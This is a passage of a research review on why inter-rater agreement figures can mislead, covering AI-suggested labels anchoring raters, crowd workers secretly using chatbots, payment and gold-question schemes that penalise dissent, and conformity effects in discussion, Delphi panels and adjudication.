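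Raters who saw suggestions reported a better understanding of the task and of the community, and the New York groups also felt surer of their answers. Raters with suggestions spent 66 to 91 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters failed 11.6% of the simple comprehension checks, with no significant difference between groups. The anchoring therefore does not seem to have come from inattention.

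Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels. Its average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the majority of raters who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from changing the reference labels. A company that has people review a model's labels and then grades the model against the results will get the higher score. The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. Unaided majorities found only 4 excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's list found 19.

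The assisted labels are not necessarily worse. Raters can easily overlook one of the 20 boxes, and a suggestion may draw their attention to a label that fits. The unaided majority is also an imperfect reference, because agreement was low to medium even without suggestions. Comparing the group that saw GPT-4's labels with the group that saw Llama's could help show whether raters were copying. The two groups should choose much the same labels if the suggestions only reminded raters of ones that fit, whereas copying should make each group's labels closer to those of the model it saw.

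### Tidier boundaries or changed meanings

Pre-annotation can standardise unimportant details, or it can change what raters think an item shows. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to separate these two effects in a pilot study of video labelling. Eighteen university volunteers watched surveillance-style clips and marked when each event began and ended, what it was and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five others for which a model had already proposed events and labels. The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds. They also raised pairwise consistency, a chance-corrected measure of how similarly two people divide up a video, from 0.62 to 0.67.

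Raters who marked the same event agreed more closely on its timing when they had suggestions. The spread of start times fell from 1.10 to 0.80, and the spread of end times fell from 2.10 to 1.21. The variety of event labels, measured as entropy, hardly changed (1.18 without suggestions and 1.17 with them), and the entropy of the normal and abnormal labels fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. Gutiérrez and colleagues cautiously conclude that the suggestions mostly helped people place boundaries and did not greatly reduce the variety of their labels.

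The entropy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they measure the mix of labels in a video, not whether raters agreed. Two raters who both call the first half of a video normal and the second half abnormal produce the same entropy as two who disagree about both halves. Tidier boundaries may not explain the rise in consistency either. The consistency measure compares labels in 25-second blocks, but raters who adjusted the model's boundaries moved them by little more than a second on average. Shifts that small would rarely change the label of a whole block.

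The editing records are more informative. Raters left 24% of the suggested events unchanged and relabelled about half, so they were not simply accepting the suggestions. But they deleted none, and Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that people can edit a suggestion heavily and still base their answer on it.

The study also compared each person's labels with the consensus of all six people who labelled the same video. Alignment with the consensus was about 0.64 with or without suggestions. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the model had not pulled anyone away from the human view, because each person's own labels were part of the consensus. This overlap can raise alignment considerably in small groups. If five people flip coins, each has a 69% chance of matching the group's majority, while an outsider flipping a coin has a 50% chance. If the suggestions shifted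 the assisted raters' labels, they also shifted the consensus.

### Raters who privately consult the same AI

Raters can also share an anchor that the project didn't provide. If several of them paste an item into the same chatbot and submit its answer, their matching judgements will look independent.

Attempts to measure respondents' AI use have mostly looked at written answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of workers on the crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise texts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more ordinary survey, about privacy and drones, in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if respondents copied questions and pasted text back in, pasted text as often as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific,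 a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none, but the groups were too small to show that the request made the difference.

Respondents suspected of using AI gave similar answers. Asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of these 46 respondents named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, the average similarity in meaning between two answers was 0.535 among suspected AI users and 0.347 among the rest. Some of the similarity may also come from a few people filling in the survey many times, since 40.8% of respondents in the main Mechanical Turk survey had closely related internet addresses.

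The arithmetic from the 100 comments gives a rough idea of how much such rates could raise an agreement coefficient. If some raters copy the same AI answer and the rest are evenly and independently split, kappa is the square of the share who copy. Kappa is less than 0.01 if 8% copy, 0.16 if 40% do, and 0.70 if 83.7% do, even though the raters have no opinion in common. This is close to a worst case, because people who use different models or prompts will not always get the same answer, although different models do share many errors. The rates may also be quite different for ratings than for written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better only has to click on one, so there is no pasted text to detect.

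Researchers are aware of the problem but have no reliable way to detect it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each reported by 28 of the 44, while 14 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Speed may be a poor clue, because Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than other respondents, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, though the difference was not statistically significant.

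The same thing happens among people who train chatbots. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is a September report for 404 Media, based on internal documents and interviews, about contractors who improve OpenAI's models. The work can include rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, and some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said it happened "all the time". Mercor, a company that hires some of these contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers to use them or to tell colleagues why they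 are under suspicion.

The report shows that the practice exists but not how common it is, since nobody can count the contractors who avoided detection. If some of them asked ChatGPT to judge its own answers, the reward model would learn the chatbot's preferences as if they were people's. The coefficient would not reveal this, because copied answers raise agreement, just as careful work does. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random. Random answers are easier to detect because they lower agreement.

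### When a suggestion helps

When an item has a correct answer, a good suggestion can increase agreement by helping more raters get it right. Whether it does depends on how often the suggestion is correct and whether raters notice when it is not. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors by having 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mixed-up digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and people flagged fewer errors if they then had to enter the correct figure.

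Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them. The answer can depend on how many raters a project uses, as a worked example shows. Suppose unaided raters are right on 80% of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently, while a model is right on 90% of the same items. Raters who see the model's suggestions keep 95% of the correct suggestions but catch only 31% of the wrong ones, the same rate as for the hardest errors in the experiment.

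| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 80% | 89% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 87% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94% | 92% |

The suggestions make each rater more accurate and greatly increase agreement, but they make the final labels from five raters slightly worse. A majority vote removes mistakes that raters make separately, but not a wrong suggestion that most of them accept. A project should therefore use this model's suggestions if it has one rater per item but not if it has five, at least if accuracy is all that matters.

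To show that suggestions helped, a project would have to assign raters at random to work with or without them, then compare both groups' answers with reference answers from people who had not seen the suggestions and whose ratings were not part of the test. It should count separately how often raters accepted wrong suggestions, and check the final labels as well as individual raters' answers. Higher agreement or confidence is not enough to show improvement, since Schroeder and colleagues found that raters grew more confident on a task where nobody knew whether their answers had improved. For contested items, where no reference answer can be correct, the project should instead compare the answers with the range that unaided raters give. Suggestions that remove slips should leave that range largely intact.

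How a project presents suggestions also matters. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people reviewed a model's labels for images used in autonomous driving, over 1,800 trials. Showing them where the model was unsure of an object's position improved the labels and saved time. This is a favourable case for suggestions, because the object has a real position that the reviewer can check in the image.

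A project can also ask for the rater's own answer before showing a suggestion. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026) had 18 people try such a tool. Its users first judge whether social media posts are relevant to a topic, and can then ask for an AI's labels and accept or reject them. The study did not compare the accuracy of people and AI, so it cannot show whether seeing the AI's labels led to better answers. But a project that keeps each rater's labels from before and after the suggestions can calculate agreement for both, and only the first figure measures agreement among raters who had not yet seen the suggestions.

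## Pay, gold questions and the cost of dissent

A rater who has formed an opinion without seeing anyone else's answer may still submit a different answer if it pays better. Projects want to reward careful work, but they usually don't know the right answer to a new item, so they reward raters for matching an answer that staff fixed in advance or that another rater gave.

### How projects score raters

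Some projects score raters on hidden gold questions, and others compare each rater with a second rater or with the majority. Depending on the score, the project may pay a bonus, reject the work without paying for it, or shut the rater out. One rater interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report on US data workers by AWU-CWA (a branch of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, said his employer scored him every week on quality-control tasks. Another had to reach 97% accuracy using guidance that did not cover many of the AI answers that came up.

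Losing access to a platform usually costs a worker far more than one unpaid item. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela, where workers earned about $20 a week on average and some tasks paid a few cents. Suppose one of these workers expects another six months of work, worth about $520, and each wrong gold answer raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point. A wrong answer then has an expected cost of $5.20, about a hundred times the pay for a five-cent task. The platforms also withheld earnings until they reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost the money.

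### Paying raters to match each other

Suppose a rater favours answer B but expects 70% of other raters to choose A. If the project pays her for matching one other rater, she has a 70% chance of being paid if she says A and a 30% chance if she says B. If it pays her for matching the majority of five other raters, her chance of being paid for answering honestly falls to about 16%, because A will win that vote about 84% of the time.

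*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) states the general rule that when raters are paid for matching each other, a rater's expected reward for an answer depends on the chance that the other rater gives it too. An honest answer therefore earns her the most only if she thinks it is also the one the other rater is most likely to give. Most raters meet that condition on clear items, but those who know they hold a minority view do not.

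Changing the payment formula cannot fully solve this. Suppose a second rater favours A and also expects 70% of others to say A. The project sees only the raters' answers, so under any payment rule both raters expect the same pay as each other for saying A, and likewise for saying B. The same answer therefore maximises expected pay for both, and one of them has to misreport to give it.

The effect on agreement can be large. Suppose there are 100 contested items, and 70% of raters favour A on half of them and 70% favour B on the other half. Two raters who report their own views match on 58% of the items (0.7² + 0.3²), for a kappa of 0.16. If both instead submit the answer they expect the majority to give, and each guesses the majority correctly 90% of the time, they match on 82% and kappa is 0.64, even though their own views haven't changed.

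Raters can also earn the payment without judging the items. If everyone else calls every comment harmless, a rater who does the same matches every time. They all earn the maximum, but their labels don't show which comments are harmful. No rater can earn more by being the only one to switch to honest answers, so this is an *equilibrium*, a situation where each person is already doing the best they can given what the others do.

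Researchers who study *peer prediction*, the design of payments that reward honesty by comparing raters' answers, have long recognised such equilibria. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows mathematically how raters could drift into one without conspiring. In its example, graders mark essays "high" or "low". Each grader's impression combines something all graders see with some noise of their own. An average impression is 0, and a teacher asks for "high" whenever the impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but other graders' impressions will probably be closer to average, and the chance that another grader's exceeds 0.1 is only about 48%. "Low" therefore pays slightly better. Once the graders nearest the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and the same reasoning applies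 to the next few graders, until everybody marks every essay "low".

Percent agreement rises throughout this process. With the threshold at 0, two graders in this model agree on about 67% of essays and kappa is 0.33. By the time they mark only 5% of essays "high", they agree on about 92%, but kappa has fallen to about 0.20. Someone who tracked only percent agreement would think the graders were improving. The model assumes graders know how others tend to answer and adjust to it, which real graders may do slowly or not at all.

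As a remedy, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 to subtract a penalty based on how often raters would match across unrelated items. The expected payment is then observed agreement minus expected agreement, which is the numerator of kappa. Two raters who say yes to everything earn 1 − 1 = 0, while raters who agree on 80% of items with an even mix of answers earn 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Frongillo and colleagues find that this makes giving the same answer to everything unattractive, but that raters often settle on a single threshold that the designer cannot choose. They suggest asking for finer answers, such as low, medium and high, then converting these to two categories, which gives the designer more control.

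Even with the penalty, the rater who favours B can earn more by answering A. If A and B are equally common across the batch, she loses 0.5 whichever she answers, so A still pays 0.4 more. On the 100 contested items, honest raters would earn an average of 0.08 each per item, and raters who guessed the majority answer with 90% accuracy would earn 0.32. Raters could also coordinate on something irrelevant, such as the first word of each essay. Their answers would then vary between essays and match perfectly, so neither the penalty nor kappa would reveal the coordination.

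### An experiment on pay and honesty

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction scheme. Mechanical Turk workers played a repeated game in which each received a signal and only had to report it. The researchers explained in general terms how the payments worked and showed what each outcome would pay. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that participants told the truth more often when their pay was fixed than when it depended on one another's reports. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the peer-prediction payments encouraged participants to coordinate on untruthful answers, while many people with no financial reason to be honest were honest anyway.

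The experiment favored fixed pay because reporting the signal took almost no effort. On a real project, a rater on fixed pay can save time by not reading the item. The researchers also did not tell participants that honest reporting was one of the equilibria, which an ordinary project could easily do. Finally, participants reported signals they were given in a game rather than their own opinions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would defend a view about hate speech more stubbornly than a signal they have no stake in, or give it up just as readily.

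*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 schemes for eliciting honest answers and finds limited and generally weak evidence that they increase honesty. It describes a 2020 forecasting trial on Mechanical Turk in which every group, whatever its pay scheme, had a larger average error than random guessing would have.

### When gold questions are contested

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) considers raters who decide both whether to make an effort and what to report, and argues that peer prediction makes things worse. Its alternative is to check some answers against a trusted source, as gold questions do. A rater who calls everything harmless will fail every gold question that contains an insult, however many colleagues do the same. But gold questions reward the answer the staff chose, and attentive people disagree about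 that answer when the item is contested.

Suppose 20% of the gold questions are contested and the pass mark is 80%. A careful rater gets 95% of the clear ones right but disagrees with the staff answer on every contested one. Her expected score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.76, so she must change some answers or expect to lose the work. Because she can't tell which questions are gold, she has to change her answers on ordinary contested items too.

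Changing a fifth of her contested answers would raise her expected score to exactly 0.80, the pass mark, but she could still fail a given test. The table assumes that each test has 50 gold questions, 40 clear and 10 contested, so she needs 40 matching answers to pass.

| Contested answers she changes | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 13% | Almost none |
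| 2 of 10 | 68% | 2% |
| 4 of 10 | 95% | 61% |
| 6 of 10 | Over 99% | 97% |

With weekly tests, she would have to give up more than half of her dissenting answers to be fairly sure of keeping the job for ten weeks. Under a harsher pass mark of 97%, even a rater who never made a mistake on a clear item would fail on average if she dissented on more than 3% of the gold questions.

For the whole pool, suppose that all items are yes-or-no questions with an even mix of answers, 20% of them are contested, and 60% of raters share the staff's view on the contested items. If everybody answers honestly, two raters match on about 83% of all items and kappa is 0.66. If all the dissenters give in, they match on about 92% and kappa is 0.85. Kappa is also 0.85 if the dissenters refuse and the project either dismisses them all or keeps them but deletes their ratings. The score therefore does not show whether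 raters hid their opinions, lost their jobs or had their ratings deleted.

### Guessing what the client wants

Raters can give the rewarded answer only if they can work out what it is. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. Clients normally supplied the categories, and staff defined quality as doing what the client expects. When one potential client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team still tried to guess what the client would value most, according to its quality analyst. A reviewer remembered being certain of an interpretation on an earlier project, then deciding she had been wrong all along when the client rejected it.

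Most annotators did not feel that anyone was imposing categories on them. In Sofia, annotators sorted photographs of faces by sex, ethnicity and age, with "old" starting at 65. When the researchers asked how anyone could tell, the annotator managing the project zoomed in on the skin around one person's eyes and said that everything was clear. Nobody on the project had asked him a question about the task. Miceli and colleagues argue that the annotators had come to see arbitrary categories as natural because they trusted the client's authority. The annotators may instead have agreed with the labels, or been reluctant to criticise a client in front of a visitor. Several of the Sofia interviews were also in English, which some of the annotators spoke poorly. If the labels did seem obvious to them, they did not agree out of fear of losing pay.

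Miceli and Posada found clearer signs of pressure in 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with data workers, managers and clients, covering the Venezuelan platforms and a company in Buenos Aires. Gonzalo, a worker who labelled hateful posts, said that the client would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, though a Latino would interpret it differently. Anyone who applied their own standard would have the work marked wrong. One set of instructions included the statement "We value your individual opinion", followed by a threat to ban raters who gave "low quality responses" and withhold their pay. A rater cannot tell from such a document whether an unusual opinion counts as low quality.

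Workers also help each other find the acceptable answers. In private online groups, Venezuelan workers shared guides in Spanish that translated the categories, gave examples and explained how to avoid a ban. Many of these workers read little English, so the guides must have cleared up misunderstandings. But raters who follow the same guide also adopt its author's guesses about what the client wants, and the project may not know the guide exists.

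The documents show that clients made such threats, and workers explained in interviews how they understood them. Neither study compared labels collected with and without a threat, so the studies cannot show how many answers the threats changed. The studies are also not independent, because both use fieldwork at the same Buenos Aires company and quote some of the same people. Miceli and Posada recruited platform workers through online groups and personal referrals, so these workers were probably more likely than most to know about the guides.

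### Unclear standards and dependence on the work

For the US report, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear; 50% said they were somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some never learned why a company had rejected their work. A former worker on the platform Outlier said projects were subjective but the company liked to call them objective. This worker, a business expert, had also been marked down by a reviewer who was not one, and said managers advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

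Unclear standards may lower or raise agreement. Raters who cannot tell what the project requires may guess differently from one another, which lowers it. They may also choose the most conventional answer because it seems safest, and if most raters do that, agreement goes up. The survey included no questions about this.

Of the respondents, 31% said that a company had suspended them, and 88% of those had received no pay during the suspension. Not every suspension is about a rater's answers, since automated systems also flag suspected rule-breaking. The union and its partner recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages do not describe US data workers in general. They do show that unpaid suspensions happen to more than a few people.

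The threat of suspension matters most to people who need the income. In the US survey, 45% of respondents had no other job. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes European research in which only about 8% of data workers depended entirely on the work, and this group suffered most from poor conditions. The same pass mark could therefore suppress much more dissent in one pool than in another.

Munir and colleagues make the strongest claim about these pressures. In their review of 346 papers, they write that the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural truths and guess "what the requester wants", which they call *performative alignment*. The claim rests on only three of the 346 papers, one of which is Miceli and Posada's. It is well supported as a description of what some workers experience, but how often this happens, and on what share of items,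 is unknown.

### Checks that leave room for dissent

Projects have good reasons to check their raters. Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers failed about one in nine simple comprehension checks, and Xu and Malkin suspected more than four in five of their Mechanical Turk respondents of using AI. Without checks, a project recruiting from such a pool could get very few independent human judgements. Fixed pay would not help, because it rewards whoever finishes fastest.

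A check can catch much of this without punishing dissent. The next table gives the chance that each of three kinds of rater passes a test of yes-or-no questions. The first two columns use the same 50 gold questions as before, and the last leaves out the 10 contested ones.

| Rater | 80% of all 50 | 70% of all 50 | 80% of the 40 clear ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, but dissents on every contested item | 13% | 99% | Over 99% |
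| Matches the staff's answer 75% of the time on any item | 26% | 84% | 30% |
| Guesses at random | 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

The original test is twice as likely to pass the mediocre rater as the careful dissenter. Lowering the pass mark to 70% lets the dissenter pass and still stops nearly all random guessers, but it also lets most mediocre raters through. Testing only on clear items works better because it passes almost every careful dissenter and rejects most of the others. None of these tests would stop a rater who pastes the items into a good chatbot, because the chatbot would probably answer the clear ones correctly.

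Staff who write the gold answers among themselves may not notice which items other people would dispute. To find out, they could have a varied group of raters answer the candidate questions without penalty, then use as gold only those on which nearly everyone agrees. For contested items, the project could show a rater the same item again some weeks later and check whether the answer is the same. A rater who says yes to everything would pass that check but fail the clear gold questions.

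## Discussion, visible ratings and repeated rounds

Raters who are paid for matching one another have to guess the others' answers, but raters in a meeting or on a platform that displays earlier votes can hear or see them. Suppose four of five raters have labelled a comment harmless, while the fifth recognises one of its words as a local slur. All five may end up agreeing that the comment is harmful, because she explains the word and the others learn from her, or that it is harmless, because she gives way to the majority.

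In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished *informational influence*, accepting what other people say as evidence about reality, from *normative influence*, going along with what they expect. The number or status of the people who disagree with a rater can influence her in either way. She may take four matching answers as a sign that she has missed something, even if nobody gives a reason, or she may just not want to hold up the meeting. Four matching answers are weaker evidence, though, if three of the raters copied the first.

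### Answers given aloud and in private

The best-known experiments on conformity used a task that people almost never get wrong alone. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked 123 male college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat with a group of people, usually seven to nine, who were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, these people all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. The students were wrong on 36.8% of those trials, compared with 0.7% for 37 people who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. About a quarter of the students never gave a wrong answer, and another quarter or so gave one on at least eight of the 12 trials.

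In a variation, 14 students heard the same wrong answers but wrote down their own, and their error rate was 12.5%. So most of the conformity seems to have depended on having to speak in front of the group. Even the written answers were not fully private, since all but one of these students assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students and varied the conditions. Each student judged two series of lines, with 24 misleading trials in all. In the anonymous conditions, partitions separated the students, and lights on a panel showed answers that supposedly came from three others.

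| Condition | Average errors in the group's direction, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after writing down one's own answer | 1.67 |

Anonymity helped only a little, perhaps because some students did not realise they were anonymous. The prize doubled the errors even though it rewarded accuracy, and seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. A labelling team with a shared quality target could have the same problem. Writing an answer first, on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected, cut the errors by about three quarters. It might also make people keep answers they should change, but this experiment could not test that, because the group was always wrong when it disagreed with the student.

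Asch tested American students in the 1950s, and Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found the same kind of conformity when they repeated his line experiment with 210 people in Bern. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed. A wrong answer about a line is easy to recognise as conformity, but a changed political answer could also mean that the person found the others convincing. Labels for insults or helpfulness are ambiguous in the same way. Real colleagues are also right more often than Asch's actors were, so agreeing with them will often make a rater more accurate.

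### Estimates that converge

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues removed most of the social pressure. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle, and asked factual questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average estimate, everyone's estimates or, in the control condition, nothing about the others. They earned money for being close to the truth in any round, but not for matching one another.

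When students could see others' estimates, the spread within groups shrank sharply, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. Estimates hardly converged in the control condition, so the feedback caused the convergence, not the repetition. Students who saw others' estimates also became more confident than those in the control condition.

These results do not mean that the individual students failed to improve. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that links three quantities:

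squared error of the group average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group average. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the average squared error of the individual estimates must fall by the same amount. For example, if three people each move three quarters of the way towards their average, the group's error stays the same but diversity falls to one sixteenth of its original value.

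| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 70, 90, 110 | 85, 90, 95 |
| Average squared error of individuals | 367 | 117 |
| Diversity | 267 | 17 |
| Squared error of the group average | 100 | 100 |

The individual estimates are closer to the truth on average, but the group's answer is still 90. The range of estimates also no longer includes the truth, so it would mislead an outsider who used it as a guide. Lorenz and colleagues observed a milder version of this, in which the truth moved from the centre of the range towards its edge. As with suggested answers, a project with one rater per item may therefore gain accuracy, while one that averages many raters may gain none and lose the information in their spread.

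Other experiments have found improvements. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. This measures individual error, so some of the gain could come from the averaging in the table. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found comparable gains whether people saw all the estimates or only their average. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and concluded that network structure alone cannot explain whether influence helps, because the effect also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. A group whose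 first estimates share a bias will converge on a biased answer.

### A planted first vote

A single visible vote can change later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments either to receive a false first vote or to be left alone. Randomisation matters because a comment with many up-votes may simply be good, rather than helped by an early vote.

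A planted up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 readers would otherwise have voted it up, 66 would. It also raised final ratings by 25% on average. Planted down-votes drew some further down-votes, but other readers' corrective up-votes roughly cancelled these out, leaving no similar lasting effect. Duncan Watts, who also studies social influence, suggested to MIT News that a general habit of voting up on this site might explain the asymmetry. Up-votes led to further up-votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news.

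A planted vote could raise a comment's rating by changing readers' opinions or by attracting different voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. The planted votes attracted more voters, but there was little evidence that these voters were unusually positive, and subgroups of users changed their share of up-votes. For labelling projects, only the change in how people vote matters much, because raters usually have to answer every assigned item. A labelling tool that shows the previous rater's answer repeats the experiment on every item, but without a control group.

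### The Delphi method

Some methods deliberately use feedback to bring people's answers closer together. In the *Delphi method*, which Sackman traces to the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s, experts on a panel answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a controlled summary of the panel's answers, and answer again, over several rounds. The result is a statistical summary of the final round, such as a median. Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group. RAND intended the anonymity and controlled feedback to reduce the effects of dominant individuals and of pressure to conform.

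The procedure keeps a senior expert from intimidating a junior one face to face. But the students in Zurich also answered anonymously over several rounds with statistical feedback, and their answers converged without a significant gain in group accuracy. Answers from a panel of lights also swayed most of Deutsch and Gerard's students, even though the students responded anonymously.

Researchers have tested Delphi more directly by giving panels false feedback. Cyphert and Gant reported in 1971 that a panel rated one statement below average, then above average after false feedback. They concluded that the method could mould opinion as well as collect it. A single statement is weak evidence, since ratings can drift between rounds for other reasons. In a stronger test, researchers give the panel false feedback on half of the statements and true feedback on the rest, so any general drift affects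 both halves. If answers follow the false figures, the panel's convergence under true feedback can't be taken as evidence that the experts re-examined the question and reached the same view.

The level of consensus a Delphi study reports also depends on when the study stops. Suppose 20 experts vote on whether a risk is serious, and the organisers will declare consensus once 75% give the same answer. In the first round, 12 say yes, which is 60%. After seeing this result, three of the other eight switch to yes, and the study stops with 15 of 20. The report may say that the experts reached consensus, but if those three had kept their first answers, the panel would still have been divided and the organisers could have run another round.

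Organisers can instead stop when answers no longer change much, which allows a panel to finish in two stable camps. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) tested six rounds and found that groups became stable after the fourth, which is usually the last round in a classic Delphi. But stability does not show that the experts were persuaded, because a panel may also stop changing once everyone who was going to conform has done so, and this can happen quickly. When Asch extended his experiment to 36 misleading trials, students who had resisted for the first eight never gave in afterwards, and the overall error rate stayed fairly constant.

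The panel can also reach the threshold without anyone changing their mind. If four of the eight who said no drop out after the first round, the remaining vote is 12 of 16, or 75%. Dissenters may have more reason than others to leave, particularly if each round asks people with unusual answers to justify them. Organisers can reveal this by publishing the first-round answers of those who left and by also calculating the final share from the original panel, which here is 12 of 20, or 60%.

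### Meetings that settle labels

Labelling projects often hold *adjudication* meetings, where raters discuss the items they disagreed on until they settle each label or a senior colleague decides. If a project calculated agreement after the meeting, kappa would be 1.00 regardless of how each label was settled, so the coefficient has to be calculated from the labels that raters gave before they met.

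Unanimity within a meeting is also weak evidence of what another meeting would decide. Suppose 60% of possible raters favour A on a contested item, and panels of five always adopt their initial majority's view. Every panel will be unanimous, but each will choose A only about 68% of the time. Two panels will therefore reach the same verdict on about 57% of such items, only slightly more than the 52% for two individual raters. Giving some items to two separate panels would reveal this disagreement.

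Discussion can also train raters for later work. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe recruiting eight Burmese speakers, all of whom followed politics, to label Facebook posts before Myanmar's 2020 election. They worked in pairs. Each day for four days, both members of a pair independently labelled the same 100 new posts, then discussed their disagreements on a call with the project's training facilitator. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% on the first batch to 93% on the fourth.

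The raters labelled each new batch before discussing it, so the rise is not just a record of what they settled on the calls. But their use of the labels also changed. The chance, kappa and overlap figures in this table are approximations from the published counts.

| | First batch | Fourth batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement within pairs | 68.75% | 93% |
| Posts labelled as hate speech, average per rater | 36% | 5% |
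| Agreement expected by chance | 59% | 90% |
| Kappa based on these averages | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Posts flagged by both raters, as a share of posts flagged by either | 39% | 21% |

Most of the rise in percent agreement came from raters saying "no" far more often. One rater flagged 76 posts in the first batch and four in the second. Of the posts in the fourth batch that at least one rater in a pair labelled hate speech, both raters did so only about a fifth of the time. That figure rests on about 36 posts, too few to show that agreement on hate speech got worse, but there is no sign that it improved. Nkemelu and colleagues chose percent agreement because kappa can be zero when two raters match on 99 of 100 posts. But Artstein and Poesio's defence of such low kappas applies here, because hate speech was the rare category and the one that mattered.

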